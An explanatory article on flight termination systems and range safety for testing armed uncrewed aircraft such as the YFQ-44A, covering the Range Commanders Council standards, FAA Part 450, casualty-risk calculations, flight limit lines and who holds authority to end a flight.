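# Flight termination systems and range safety in testing autonomous weapons

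## What a flight termination system is and who controls it

A flight termination system is equipment that ends the flight of a missile or uncrewed aircraft, on command or automatically, so that neither the vehicle nor its debris can reach people or property. Test ranges use it on vehicles that could otherwise fly beyond the ground and airspace the range has cleared. It is part of range safety, the practice of protecting the public and range workers from vehicles under test. Range safety began with ballistic rockets in the 1940s and now extends to armed aircraft flown by software.

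One such aircraft, the YFQ-44A, fired an air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert in California on July 10, 2026. The date comes from the caption of *Test phase* (2026), an official U.S. Air Force photograph. The missile was inert and the target was digital, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). Anduril builds the jet for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, whose uncrewed aircraft are to fly alongside crewed fighters.

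If a test aircraft turned toward a town, its operator would probably first try to bring it back over the ordinary control link. On a range that requires a flight termination system, a range safety officer, who answers to the range and not to the program, generally compares the aircraft's position with limits set before the flight. If the aircraft reaches a limit, the officer sends a radio command to a separate receiver on board. The command stops the engine or moves the control surfaces so that the aircraft can no longer glide, and it comes down on ground that the range has emptied. In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force did not disclose whether the aircraft it tested carried such a system.

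The program's other design, the YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after takeoff on April 6, 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics, the manufacturer, traced the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and center of gravity, corrected the software, and resumed flying in May (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). By the end of November, the YFQ-42A had fired its first missile and the Air Force had ordered both designs into production (Rogoway, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons Bay*, 2026). A safeguard that runs through the same software that flies the aircraft may be affected by an autopilot error like this one, which is a good reason to put the means of ending the flight somewhere else.

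Range safety began in response to two rockets that went astray in May 1947. On May 15, a captured German V-2 that the US Army launched from White Sands Proving Ground in New Mexico landed three miles from the town of Alamogordo. StarDate's *Duck and Cover!* (2022) recounts that two weeks later another V-2, which should have flown north, veered south across the Mexican border. It hit about four miles from the center of Ciudad Juárez and left a crater 24 feet deep and 40 feet across, but hurt no one. Time's *Safety Man*, a profile of the White Sands flight safety officer Herbert Karsch, reports that the range's leaders then told him to find a way to control the rockets. Karsch had two observers track each rocket by telescope, one following its east-west movement and the other its north-south movement. Each looked through a screen marked with curved lines, and a rocket that crossed a line was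 likely to leave the range. Karsch could then cut off its fuel by radio or, in bad cases, send a second signal that blew off its nose so that it might fall nearby at low speed. Later, an analog computer used data from two tracking telescopes to predict where each rocket would land.

### The equipment and the system around it

The main American standard for this equipment is the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), usually cited as RCC 319. US government test ranges agree on common standards through the Council. RCC 319 defines a flight termination system as everything on the vehicle that serves to end the flight, including the wiring, the power supply and the devices that keep any explosives safe until needed. Parts of the vehicle that share a termination function, or could interfere with one, can also count as part of the system. A program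 therefore cannot remove a function from the range's oversight by moving it into the program's own flight computer.

Termination must be irrevocable once it starts. The falling vehicle and its debris must stay clear of every protected area, even in the worst wind the planners assume. The standard requires the system to have a reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 percent confidence.

People on the ground must also know where the vehicle is, so the Range Commanders Council defines a larger unit, the flight safety system, which consists of the flight termination system, a method of tracking the vehicle and a method of receiving status data from it. Tracking lets the range safety officer see that the vehicle is heading for a limit. Status data can include the strength of the radio signal at the vehicle's receiver, which gives an early indication of whether a command would get through. Some flight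 safety systems also let the range send commands to the vehicle's own flight controls, if they still work, and put it into a recovery mode, which may save the aircraft.

In command destruct, a person on the range terminates the flight by radio. The range safety officer sends the command from a console, a ground transmitter broadcasts it in code, and a receiver on the vehicle decodes it and triggers the devices that end the flight. These devices may use explosives, shut down the engine, or make the aircraft aerodynamically unstable.

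Flight termination can be triggered by a radio command, by a fail-safe circuit that acts automatically when power or the command link fails, or, on some vehicles, by an onboard computer that can act without a person. Whatever the trigger, a recurring requirement is independence, which the Range Commanders Council defines strictly to mean that systems share no components or subsystems. For a remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot, the Council's standard solution is a termination path separate from the link the operator uses to fly. The operator's link can also terminate the flight as a backup, but it must not be able to override the separate path.

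### Two kinds of autonomy

In debates over policy and law, "autonomous weapon" usually means a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action. The YFQ-44A does not fit that description because, according to a U.S. Air Force announcement, a human operator decides whether to release a weapon. However, the general in charge of the program said in the same announcement that the aircraft can carry out the steps of an attack autonomously within limits the pilot has set. The Air Force uses the label "semi-autonomous" in the announcement and "autonomous aircraft" in its photo caption.

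A wider definition of an autonomous weapon is more useful for range safety. It covers any armed vehicle or munition whose software flies it or chooses its actions for at least part of the flight, regardless of who or what decides to fire. A jet that flies itself toward a town endangers the people there even if it needs a human order to fire its missile.

The autonomy under test is the software that flies such a weapon or chooses its actions. The test team wants to learn how this software behaves, so nobody can assume before the test that it will behave well. An autonomous flight termination system is separate from this software. The Range Commanders Council describes it as an independent system that replaces or supplements command destruct. It uses the vehicle's trajectory and on-board tracking data to determine whether the vehicle has met termination criteria that people set in advance,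 and if so, it ends the flight.

The autonomy under test and the termination unit may be aboard the same aircraft. If a navigation error takes the aircraft across a boundary, the termination unit compares its own position data with the stored boundary and acts on the result. It plays no part in the mission and cannot deviate from its rules. An engineer can check those rules one by one before the flight, which is seldom possible for the software that flies a combat aircraft.

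### Who may end a flight

Four parties share the work on a US range. The abbreviation "RSO" can stand for either the range safety office or the range safety officer.

- The range commander is the final authority for safety on the range. Department of Defense Instruction 3200.18 assigns the commander that responsibility.
- The range safety office is the range's own safety authority, separate from the program under test. Its staff review and approve the design of the flight safety system, monitor its tests and recommend what to do when something falls short of a requirement.
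- The range safety officer is the person responsible for safety before and during the flight itself, and decides in real time whether to terminate.
- The range user is whoever brings the vehicle: a military program, a civil agency, a company or a foreign government.

The range user designs the termination system to the agreed requirements, has it tested, and pays for much of the equipment. It also supplies or funds any special control panels the range lacks. It must give the office 30 days' notice of design reviews and tests that range staff need to travel to attend, and it cannot hold them without a range safety representative unless the office agrees.

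Under the rules of the Range Commanders Council, range safety personnel control the termination consoles, along with any keys and safety interlocks. From the time the vehicle is being assembled on the range, they also have authority over powering the flight termination system up and down, sending it signals and testing it. The range user needs their approval before doing anything that would activate the system.

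The formal reason is that the commander's responsibility for safety cannot pass to the range user, or even to another range. A range can specifically waive its hands-on control of the system. Someone else might then operate the equipment, but the commander would still be responsible for what happened.

Giving the range control of the console also keeps a conflict of interest out of the decision. A program team has strong motives to give a straying vehicle a few more seconds. The team may have spent years on the aircraft, the flight may be producing the data they need, and termination cannot be undone. An often-told story about the Juárez rocket illustrates this conflict, which exists whether or not the story is true, but the evidence for the story is thin. According to This Day in Aviation's *White Sands V-2 Launching Site*, the range safety officer wanted to send the destruct signal and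 a program scientist physically held the officer back. White Eagle Aerospace's *The Hermes II Incident* also says the officer had the authority and duty to destroy the rocket, which it identifies as a test vehicle named Hermes II with its guidance wired backwards. Both are later retellings, and they are hard to reconcile with the account in Time, which says White Sands worked out its system for stopping rockets only after Juárez.

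The two sides also carry different risks. A single fault in the termination system might destroy a vehicle that should have been left to fly, which is called inadvertent termination. If a design allows such a fault, engineers must show that it would not endanger people, and the range user must formally accept the risk to its mission. The range commander decides whether to accept risk to people, and may accept more than the range's normal criteria allow if operational requirements and national need justify it. The commander must document that decision in a waiver or its equivalent, preferably before the flight. Range safety is thus independent of the program but has no absolute veto, since the safety office is under a commander who also has a duty to get tests done.

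When a program flies on several ranges, the ranges choose a lead range safety office to coordinate their answers. The lead office cannot accept a design for another range's commander. A range that took no part in the original agreement can reinstate requirements that the others dropped.

### The Range Commanders Council and its documents

The cover of RCC 319 lists NASA and 19 military test centers, wings and ranges. They include White Sands, where the 1947 rockets flew, and the 412th Test Wing, which took part in the YFQ-44A firing. The Council publishes a numbered series of range safety documents, four of which matter most for testing autonomous weapons.

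Document 319 covers the design, testing, analysis and paperwork of the termination system itself. Document 321, the Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), sets out how much risk to people, ships, aircraft and other assets a range may tolerate from missiles, rockets, artillery, space launches and re-entering vehicles. It excludes uncrewed aircraft, which come under document 323, the Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018). That document is meant to help a commander answer the question "Is this vehicle safe to fly on my range?" It mainly covers experimental aircraft, which have no airworthiness certificate. Document 324 deals with satellite and inertial tracking, but its performance requirements apply to every tracking source a range uses for safety.

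A single test can involve all four. In a firing like the one over the Mojave, 323 seems to govern the risk from the aircraft and 321 the risk from the missile after it leaves the rail. If either carried a termination system, 319 would apply to that system and 324 to the tracking that supports it.

Documents 321 and 323 are advisory, and each range decides how to write them into its local rules. The Range Commanders Council wrote 319, however, so that it could go into a program's contract. Its main text states what the system must achieve, while text boxes describe detailed solutions that have worked before. The range user can propose a different solution, but those in the boxes are binding unless range safety staff agree to change them. The Council calls this negotiation tailoring. The two sides review the standard line by line, and they should begin before anyone signs a contract.

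RCC 319 applies only if the responsible range safety office first determines that the vehicle needs a flight termination system.

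## Deciding whether a test needs a flight termination system

To decide whether a test needs a flight termination system, range safety staff first identify what could go wrong with the vehicle. They then try to keep every hazard inside an empty or controlled area, which is called containment. If containment is not possible, they calculate the risk to people and compare it with a limit. If the risk exceeds the limit, the test needs safeguards, and a flight termination system is one of several options. The range commander then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

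The Range Commanders Council sets the criteria for uncrewed aircraft in document 323. It requires safeguards when the hazard analysis shows they are needed, or when the flight would otherwise fail the criteria for casualties, property damage or midair collision. It does not require a flight termination system for every uncrewed aircraft, but one that endangers nobody on the ground may still need such a system, because it could stray into other traffic or onto a fuel depot.

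### Identifying the hazards

The range user gives the range a safety history of the aircraft, including past mishaps, what the program did about them and an estimated mishap rate. The user also supplies a hazard analysis covering single failures that could be critical and common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several components. The analysis must include software, training and any hazards specific to that range. If the analysis is not acceptable, range safety staff or another safety office may do their own.

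The Range Commanders Council's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Mishap Taxonomy for Range Safety Reviews* (2016) provides a checklist based on past accidents. It lists both the flight control computer and the center of gravity as sources of lost control, and the YFQ-42A crash in April 2026 involved both. It includes independent flight termination systems because they can end a flight by mistake. It also lists undirected flight, or "flyaway", in which the aircraft continues under power but does not respond to its operator.

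Flyaways are the main reason to want a termination system. An aircraft that loses its engine comes down within gliding distance, but one with a working engine and a faulty autopilot may fly until its fuel runs out. The autonomy under test could also cause a flyaway by choosing a bad heading when every component is working, and an analysis of component failures alone would miss that.

Document 323 makes some allowance for unidentified hazards, which the Council calls epistemic because they arise from a lack of knowledge. An experimental aircraft with few flight hours may have undiscovered operating limits and untried emergency procedures, so the test team must consider unexpected flight behavior. The team lists the dangerous outcomes and looks for any that lack an adequate barrier or an acceptable contingency plan. It can then add a plan, change or drop the test event, or ask the responsible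 authority to accept that specific outcome.

This method suits tests of autonomous software because it starts with outcomes. Engineers can ask what would stop an aircraft that turned toward a town, even though they probably cannot list every reason the software might turn it that way.

### Trying containment

Containment is preferred for missiles as well as aircraft. In document 321, the Range Commanders Council tells ranges to strive for complete containment of normal and malfunctioning flights, and adds that containment usually costs less than a risk assessment and needs less data. Containment also removes the need to predict how often the vehicle will fail. The council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Air Vehicles Rationale and Methodology Supplement* (2001), written for the previous edition of document 323, notes that ranges typically use containment when they cannot make that prediction.

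Range staff have to verify that the ground is empty by patrolling it, watching it on video or fencing it. They also have to determine whether the aircraft could leave the cleared area. If its maximum range is too short to reach the edge, as it might be for a small drone over a large desert site, a termination system adds little to containment. A jet can usually reach the edge, so containing it depends on having a way to stop it.

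Document 323 calls for an independent and highly reliable flight safety system, such as a flight termination system, "if necessary". Staff must also check that the aircraft stays over unpopulated ground during any "fly home" routine, in which software returns it to a chosen place after it loses its control link. The range may ask for fewer additional measures as the system matures. The Council defines a system as mature when tests or flight history show that it can carry out normal and emergency procedures consistently and safely in a variety of conditions.

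These phrases leave much to the range safety office's judgment, and two offices could reasonably disagree about the same aircraft. Maturity is especially hard to judge when a program changes the software that flies the aircraft between flights, because the airframe may have flown for hundreds of hours without ever using the current version.

### Calculating the risk to people on the ground

When a range cannot contain an uncrewed aircraft, the general rule in document 323 is that the test must be no riskier than testing or operating a piloted aircraft. Expected casualties must be below one per million flight hours. A casualty is a person who is seriously injured or killed, and expected casualties are the average number calculated beforehand. The route must also avoid places such as towns, schools and stadiums, where the momentary risk could be far above the average.

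In the 2001 supplement, the Range Commanders Council justified the limit by citing a Navy instruction that classes a mishap as "improbable" if it happens less than once per million flight hours. It also cited the legislative history of a 1949 act that authorized a missile range in Florida, according to which missile tests should be "no more dangerous than conventional airplanes flying overhead." Finally, it used accident data showing that crashes of naval aircraft from 1980 to 1998 killed an average of 1.8 people outside the aircraft per million flight hours. That figure includes military personnel working around aircraft and the victims of the 1998 cable car accident in Italy.

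Naval aviation would thus have exceeded the limit that the Council based partly on naval aviation's own record. The supplement counted only deaths, while the 2018 edition also counts serious injuries but keeps the same number. One in a million is best understood as a round figure of about the right size, somewhat stricter than the historical record behind it.

The supplement calculates expected casualties per flight hour by multiplying five quantities:

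C<sub>E</sub> = P<sub>F</sub> × P<sub>D</sub> × A<sub>L</sub> × P<sub>K</sub> × S

P<sub>F</sub> is the probability of a crash per flight hour, P<sub>D</sub> is the number of people per unit of area, and A<sub>L</sub> is the lethal area, within which the falling aircraft would hit anyone present. P<sub>K</sub> is the probability that a person dies if hit, which analysts usually set at 1. The shelter factor S ranges from 0, if buildings and vehicles protect everyone, to 1, if everyone is in the open. The analyst repeats the calculation for each segment of the flight path and adds the results.

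Each input has weaknesses. Population figures usually come from a census that may be years old, and the formula assumes people are spread evenly over an area even if most of them live in one village. The lethal area depends on how the aircraft comes down. For an aircraft that falls steeply, the supplement multiplies its length by its width after adding a foot on every side to allow for the size of a person, so an aircraft 10 meters long and 9 meters wide has a lethal area of about 100 square meters. If the same aircraft glides in and slides, covering 200 meters from the point where it descends to head height to where it stops, the area grows to about 2,000 square meters.

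The crash probability is usually the hardest input to establish for a new aircraft. Analysts can use the aircraft's own record, the record of a similar type, a reliability study or a worst-case assumption, such as one crash per flight. If the aircraft has flown without failure, the supplement gives an upper bound for the failure rate at 95 percent confidence: 0.3 per hour after 10 hours, 0.1 after 30, 0.03 after 100 and 0.01 after 300. These values assume a constant failure rate λ, for which the chance of seeing no failures in T hours is e<sup>−λT</sup>. That chance falls to 5 percent when λ is about 3/T, so a program would need about 3,000 hours without a failure to show a rate of no more than one per 1,000 hours.

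The model also assumes that the system and its environment stay the same, which the Council warns may not be true during initial test flights. The assumption is even weaker for the autonomy under test, because a software update may change how the aircraft behaves and so make earlier flight hours weak evidence about the new version. Few programs could fly 3,000 hours on each version before they need an answer.

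When empirical data are lacking, Document 323 therefore allows a flight to meet the casualty criterion if it stays over sparsely populated areas and qualitative methods show that the expected casualties are negligible. The older supplement's methods include showing that the aircraft has a lower mishap rate than one of the same size that the range has already approved for the route, or that its materials are too light to be likely to injure anyone.

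A wider qualitative approach is available when the calculation is not possible, but document 323 gives two different sets of conditions for using it. An introductory passage limits it to cases where both the data are insufficient and the range cannot contain the hazard. The detailed section treats these as alternatives and adds a third, a compelling requirement for test data. Under either set, the decision authority must understand the limits of the analysis and accept the remaining risk. Without a compelling requirement, the range user must not carry out the hazardous test.

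### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an uncrewed jet crashes out of control once per 1,000 flight hours, a rate of 10<sup>−3</sup> per hour. Each time, it flies off the range and falls on countryside with 100 people per square kilometer, all in the open. Its lethal area is 100 square meters, or 10<sup>−4</sup> square kilometers. These numbers do not describe any real aircraft.

On average, 100 × 10<sup>−4</sup> = 0.01 people are within the lethal area when the aircraft comes down. Multiplying by the crash rate gives 10<sup>−5</sup> casualties per flight hour, which is ten times the limit.

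The supplement then suggests that the range user fly over fewer people, evacuate the areas at greatest risk, add a parachute to soften the impact, add a fly-home routine, fly when more people are indoors, recheck the crash rate, or install a flight termination system. The general order of preference is to design the hazard out, then add safety devices, then warning devices, and only then rely on procedures and training, which should never be the sole protection against a high-risk hazard.

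Whichever safeguard the program chooses, the range needs evidence that it works. For a termination system, the range may ask for proof that the subsystems meet document 319. A fly-home routine needs an approved software safety program and a software hazard analysis. This evidence may be hard to provide if the routine shares a computer with the autonomy under test.

Suppose the program fits a termination system that fails once in every 1,000 times the range needs it. Only one uncontrolled aircraft in 1,000 then reaches the countryside, and expected casualties fall to 10<sup>−8</sup> per flight hour, a hundredth of the limit. A system that failed once in 20 times would also pass, at 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, about half the limit. The extra reliability provides a margin for errors in the other inputs.

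The example treats aircraft failure and termination system failure as unrelated, although a fire or an electrical fault might cause both. The one-in-1,000 failure rate covers only the termination equipment, so the example also assumes that tracking works and that the range safety officer recognizes the problem and acts in time. Burning fuel, a live warhead and flying fragments could make the lethal area much larger. The average also does not show how bad the worst case could be, such as a crash into a crowded school.

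The most important assumption is that a terminated aircraft lands where there is nobody to hit. Termination cannot protect people who are already underneath.

### The risk that termination creates

A terminated aircraft still falls, whole or in pieces. The Range Commanders Council treats the danger from this fall as a conditional risk, the risk to people given that a particular event has happened. In document 321, the Council asks ranges to check that applying their mission rules and termination criteria does not create unacceptable risks.

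Ordinary expected casualties can hide this problem because they factor in the low probability that termination will be necessary. In the example, terminating the jet over countryside with 100 people per square kilometer would cause an average of 0.01 casualties. That is 1,000 times the average for an hour of flight without a termination system, because it assumes a failure has already happened, while the hourly average includes the one-in-1,000 chance of one. The higher figure is more relevant to an officer about to send the command.

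Conditional risk also shows how empty the range must be. If the system terminates the jet once per 1,000 flight hours, a range with one unprotected person per 10 square kilometers adds 10<sup>−8</sup> casualties per flight hour, which equals the risk from terminations that fail. With 10 people per square kilometer, terminations alone would bring the total to the limit of one in a million. A range with a flight termination system therefore still needs cleared ground. Where the debris falls depends on where the range sets the limits that trigger termination.

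### Limits for missiles and rockets

Document 321 sets limits on risk per mission and, in some cases, per year, with separate limits for the general public and two groups of workers. Mission-essential personnel are there for the test and accept some risk voluntarily. Neighboring operations personnel have other critical tasks nearby and know that the test is taking place. Everyone else, including other people on the base, counts as the general public. The Range Commanders Council summarizes the limits as follows, with all values in millionths (× 10<sup>−6</sup>).

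| Measure | General public | Mission-essential and neighboring operations personnel |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability that a given person becomes a casualty, per mission | 1 | 10 |
| Expected casualties, per mission | 100 | 300 |
| Probability that a given person dies, per mission (advisory) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Expected deaths, per mission (advisory) | 30 | 300 |
| Expected casualties, per year | 3,000 | 30,000 |
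| Expected deaths, per year (advisory) | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A range could thus fly 30 missions a year at the full casualty limit for the public. It may rely on the annual figure alone only for frequent operations whose risk is about one-hundredth of the per-mission limits. The document is inconsistent about the collective limit for neighboring operations personnel, which one passage sets at 200 millionths per mission instead of 300. A range that wants to be sure of complying would use the lower number.

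There is also a limit on the risk of catastrophic accidents, meaning those with many casualties. The tolerable probability falls faster than the number of casualties rises, so an accident that could injure 100 people must be less than one-hundredth as likely as one that could injure a single person.

All these numbers are less exact than they look. The Council acknowledges that the 90 percent confidence bounds on the calculated risk of a rocket launch can span several orders of magnitude. It handles this with a one-third rule. If the calculated collective risk is below a third of the limit (about 33 millionths for the public), the range does not have to calculate the uncertainty. Above that, the range should calculate it before deciding whether the launch meets the limit.

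A factor of three is too small a margin to cover an error of several orders of magnitude. If the true risk were ten times the estimate, a launch calculated at 30 millionths would pass without further analysis while exposing the public to three times the limit. The rule is defensible mainly because the Council's recommended methods typically overestimate risk. Even when the estimate is low, the Council advises ranges to keep using measures such as clearing people from the area or fitting a flight safety system, in case the analysts have underestimated a probability or modeled a failure badly. When the vehicle's software is the unknown, the chance of such a mistake may be a better reason to fit a termination system than any calculated risk.

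### Which document covers a loitering munition

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a warhead. It circles an area until an operator or its own software finds a target, then dives into the target. It is awkward to classify because it flies like an aircraft but ends its flight like a missile.

Document 321 defers to document 323 on uncrewed aircraft. Document 323 excludes ballistic missiles, expendable targets and small drones flown under civil aviation rules, but it does not exclude expendable weapons. Neither scope statement mentions loitering munitions.

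The choice between documents 321 and 323 can decide whether the test goes ahead. A one-hour flight with 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> expected casualties among the public is well below document 321's collective limit of 10<sup>−4</sup> per mission and also passes the one-third rule, but it exceeds document 323's limit of 10<sup>−6</sup> per flight hour by a factor of 20.

Document 323 is the better fit for launch, cruise and loitering, because the main danger in those phases is an aircraft flying where it should not. Document 321 seems more suitable for a rocket booster, if the munition has one, and for the final dive with a live warhead. Document 323 provides a partial precedent for using both, noting that target drones in live-fire tests may need additional analysis under document 321. The range commander sets criteria for each type of mission, so a range can apply both documents and hold the program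 to the stricter result. The range should decide which criteria apply before the program designs its safeguards.

### A graded rule for commercial launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial space launches in the United States, decides this question differently. Under its older rules, guided expendable rockets generally needed a highly reliable flight safety system. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence for each flight termination system and each command control system. The current rules, known as Part 450, are more flexible. *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development* (Larson, Ricketson and Wilde, 2021) explained that not every mission still needs a flight safety system. The FAA (2026) announced in March that all launch and re-entry licensing would now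 take place under Part 450.

The collective limit for the public is 10<sup>−4</sup> expected casualties per launch, the same as in document 321. The *Safety criteria* of the Code of Federal Regulations add a separate test based on conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties if a given failure happens. The operator calculates how every reasonably foreseeable failure in each significant period of flight would affect areas outside its control. According to FAA workshop slides, a period is significant if it is long enough for a measure such as aborting the flight to materially reduce the harm.

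The result determines what equipment the operator needs:

- At 0.001 conditional expected casualties or fewer, the operator does not need a flight safety system to guard against high-consequence events.
- Between 0.001 and 0.01, an operator that relies on aborting the flight needs a system that meets section 450.143. The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), published as a draft for comment, proposes a reliability of at least 0.900 at 95 percent confidence as one way to comply.
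- Above 0.01, the operator needs a highly reliable system under section 450.145.

The middle tier would allow the system to fail up to 100 times as often as the 0.999 reliability required by document 319. An operator can also avoid the requirement by showing that the vehicle is reliable enough, or by physical containment, which means the vehicle lacks the energy to carry any hazard beyond the cleared area.

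The conditional test also applies to aborting a flight. The Code of Federal Regulations generally caps the conditional expected casualties from an abort at 0.01, and operators must set their limits to avoid any abort that would put the public at greater collective risk than continuing the flight.

The two approaches can give different results for the same vehicle. In the illustrative example, a crash in the countryside causes 0.01 conditional expected casualties, which is at the top of the FAA's middle tier. If the jet crashes only once per 100,000 hours, its expected casualties fall to 10<sup>−7</sup> per flight hour, and it passes under document 323 without a termination system. The result of the FAA's test stays the same because the consequences of a crash are the same, and the operator would still need a system unless it could demonstrate enough reliability.

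The FAA's approach has a clear advantage for testing autonomy because its main criterion does not depend on the crash rate, which is the least certain number when a program's software is new. Population and lethal area are also uncertain, but analysts can measure them before the first flight. However, a criterion based on consequences may require a termination system on a vehicle that would hardly ever need one, adding cost and the chance of an inadvertent termination.

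Part 450 does not govern military tests of uncrewed aircraft. A military range can still use part of it for missiles, because complying with the FAA's rule on high-consequence events is one way to meet document 321's limit on catastrophic risk.

### Accepting the risk that remains

The range commander, or a senior official the commander has designated, makes the final decision. Under document 321, range staff must give this person enough information for an informed decision. The Range Commanders Council asks for the remaining risks, the main assumptions, the size of the uncertainties and the protective measures the range has considered. It also asks for the collective risk if termination takes place and if the termination system fails, in addition to the average.

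The Council prefers the word "tolerable" to "acceptable" because no injury on a range should count as routine. A commander tolerates a risk in return for some benefit, and riskier operations need approval at a higher level. Federal and state laws take precedence over agreements with local governments, and both take precedence over the Council's criteria. A county that has negotiated stricter terms with its range can therefore hold a test to them even when the test's calculated risk is well under one in a million.

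## Setting flight limits and deciding when to terminate

A terminated vehicle keeps moving until it hits the ground, so the range safety officer has to act before it reaches a protected area. Before the flight, range safety analysts calculate how much distance the officer needs and draw a limit line that far short of the protected area.

The National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000) describes how US space launch ranges set flight limits at the time. Impact limit lines marked the boundaries that significant pieces of debris should not cross. Destruct lines lay inside them and guided the officer's decision on when to terminate a flight.

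### From the protected area to the limit line

On those ranges, the officer compared the limit line mainly with the vehicle's predicted impact point, which is where it would land if its thrust ended at that moment. A computer recalculated this point throughout the flight, ignoring air resistance to save computing time.

The predicted impact point can be far from the vehicle. Without air resistance, a jet in level flight at 250 m/s and a height of 10 km would fall for about 45 seconds and land about 11 km ahead. From 1 km, it would fall for 14 seconds and land 3.6 km ahead. Air resistance would shorten both distances.

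Analysts then allow for anything that could make the prediction wrong or carry debris past the predicted point:

- **Tracking error.** If the measured position could be wrong by 200 m, the line moves inward by 200 m. An error in measured speed also matters, because it grows during the fall. Over 45 seconds, an error of 5 m/s moves the impact point by about 225 m.
- **Wind.** A fragment that falls at 50 m/s takes 200 seconds to come down from 10 km, and a 30 m/s wind could carry it 6 km in that time.
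- **Debris spread.** An explosion or breakup throws pieces outward, and some pieces generate lift. An engine may also keep pushing briefly after the command. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required launch operators to account for all these effects.
- **Delay.** The vehicle continues under power while people and equipment react.

For commercial launches, FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) gives a method for combining most of these allowances. Analysts calculate a debris footprint, an area that contains all the hazardous debris from a breakup with at least 97 percent confidence. They can assume an average wind and add ten miles in every direction for variation, or model the wind in more detail. They also add the distance at which a piece could still hurt someone after landing, which they may take as 1,000 feet for inert debris. Fuel or explosives require a separate calculation.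 The limit line must be far enough from the protected area to keep the whole footprint outside it.

For the jet at 10 km, suppose the allowances are 0.2 km for tracking error, 1 km for delay, 1.4 km for the drift of an intact aircraft in a 30 m/s wind, and 0.3 km for the hazard around the point of impact. They add up to about 3 km, so the limit line for the predicted impact point is 3 km inside the boundary. The aircraft would be about 14 km from the boundary when its predicted impact point reached that line, because the point is 11 km ahead of it. If the aircraft might break up, the analysts would also have to check the lighter fragments, which travel less far forward but drift further.

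These margins depend on judgment as well as physics. The National Research Council noted that the launch ranges ignored small pieces of debris when they drew destruct lines. This gave vehicles a wider corridor and made unnecessary terminations less likely, but the ranges accepted that some small pieces might cross the boundary.

The FAA advises operators to put the line where termination would do the least harm, which is seldom the last point at which termination would still be safe. It also advises them to avoid dropping debris on a busy shipping lane or air corridor if another position would work, and recommends keeping the debris footprint at least ten miles from a shoreline because of coastal boat traffic. If the line is too far in, however, vehicles that are flying acceptably will cross it.

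### The time budget

The allowance for delay depends on a time budget, which runs from when the vehicle crosses a limit to when termination takes effect. The FAA considers the delay over when the predicted impact point stops moving or the engine's thrust reaches zero.

Suppose tracking data reach the display 0.5 seconds late, the officer takes 3 seconds to decide, and the command and the vehicle's equipment take another 0.5 seconds. In those 4 seconds, the vehicle travels the following distances.

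| Speed | Tracking delay (0.5 s) | Human decision (3 s) | Command and action (0.5 s) | Total (4 s) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 250 m/s | 125 m | 750 m | 125 m | 1 km |
| 1,500 m/s | 750 m | 4.5 km | 750 m | 6 km |

The human decision takes up three-quarters of this budget. According to the FAA, the human delay is usually the largest and varies a lot, while hardware delays typically total less than a second. An officer takes longer if the rules require confirmation from several tracking sources, or if the vehicle looked normal until it failed. Some officers train to act before the vehicle reaches the limit, which can make their delay negative. The FAA recommends measuring these times in simulated failures.

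The delay budget must allow for more than the average decision time, because half of all decisions may be slower. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) required the analysis to include variation in human response time. To show that debris will stay inside a cleared area, the FAA adds three standard deviations to the expected delay. If the officer's decision time has a standard deviation of 1 second and the other delays are constant, the delay budget grows from 4 seconds to 7. The distances become 1.75 km and 10.5 km.

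Even these distances are too short for a rocket under power, because its predicted impact point can move faster than the rocket. A rocket climbing at 45 degrees with speed v would land at a distance of about v²/g if its engine stopped, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This assumes flat ground and no air resistance, and ignores the height already gained. If the engine accelerates the rocket at a rate a, the impact point moves forward at 2va/g. At a speed of 1,500 m/s and an acceleration of 2g, the impact point moves at 6,000 m/s, or 24 km during a four-second delay.

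Maneuverability causes a similar problem for aircraft. Suppose the jet is flying parallel to a boundary at 250 m/s and a height of 10 km, then turns toward it without slowing down. With a sideways acceleration of 3g, it moves only about 230 m toward the boundary in four seconds, but its heading changes by 27 degrees and its predicted impact point moves more than 5 km closer. At 9g, it turns 81 degrees and the impact point moves nearly 12 km. The officer might see little change in the aircraft's position in that time.

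The range must therefore leave enough room between the planned route and the protected area for ordinary variation in the flight, a buffer so that a small deviation does not trigger termination, the distance covered during the delay, and the debris footprint. To size the buffer, the FAA has analysts simulate the fastest credible turn away from normal flight and see how far the vehicle gets in a chosen time, such as 5 seconds.

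A fast or agile vehicle may need more room than the range has. The test program can fly it lower or slower, move the route, or limit how hard it may turn, provided something other than the autonomy under test enforces that limit. The range can also clear more ground. If none of these is practical, the remaining way to save time is to have an on-board computer apply the flight limits without waiting for a human decision.

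### Mission rules and the test day

The officer has no time to debate a limit during the flight, so the range and the program agree on written mission rules beforehand. A useful rule depends on something the officer can measure at the time. "Terminate if the vehicle will endanger the town" doesn't work because it requires the officer to know the future. The FAA also warns against rules that need data the range may have lost. For example, the vehicle might drop below the tracking station's horizon before it crosses a distant limit.

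The FAA is wary of rules that require an officer to terminate an "obviously erratic" vehicle. It accepts them as a precaution against unforeseen failures, but an operator cannot rely on them in a safety analysis because people may disagree about when a vehicle has become erratic. A limit on the vehicle's rotation rate is easier to apply.

Other rules protect the termination system itself. If engineers have shown that the system works up to a certain level of vibration, the officer may have to end the flight before the vibration exceeds that level, even if the vehicle is still on course. Otherwise the system could fail, and the range would have no way to stop the vehicle if it later went off course.

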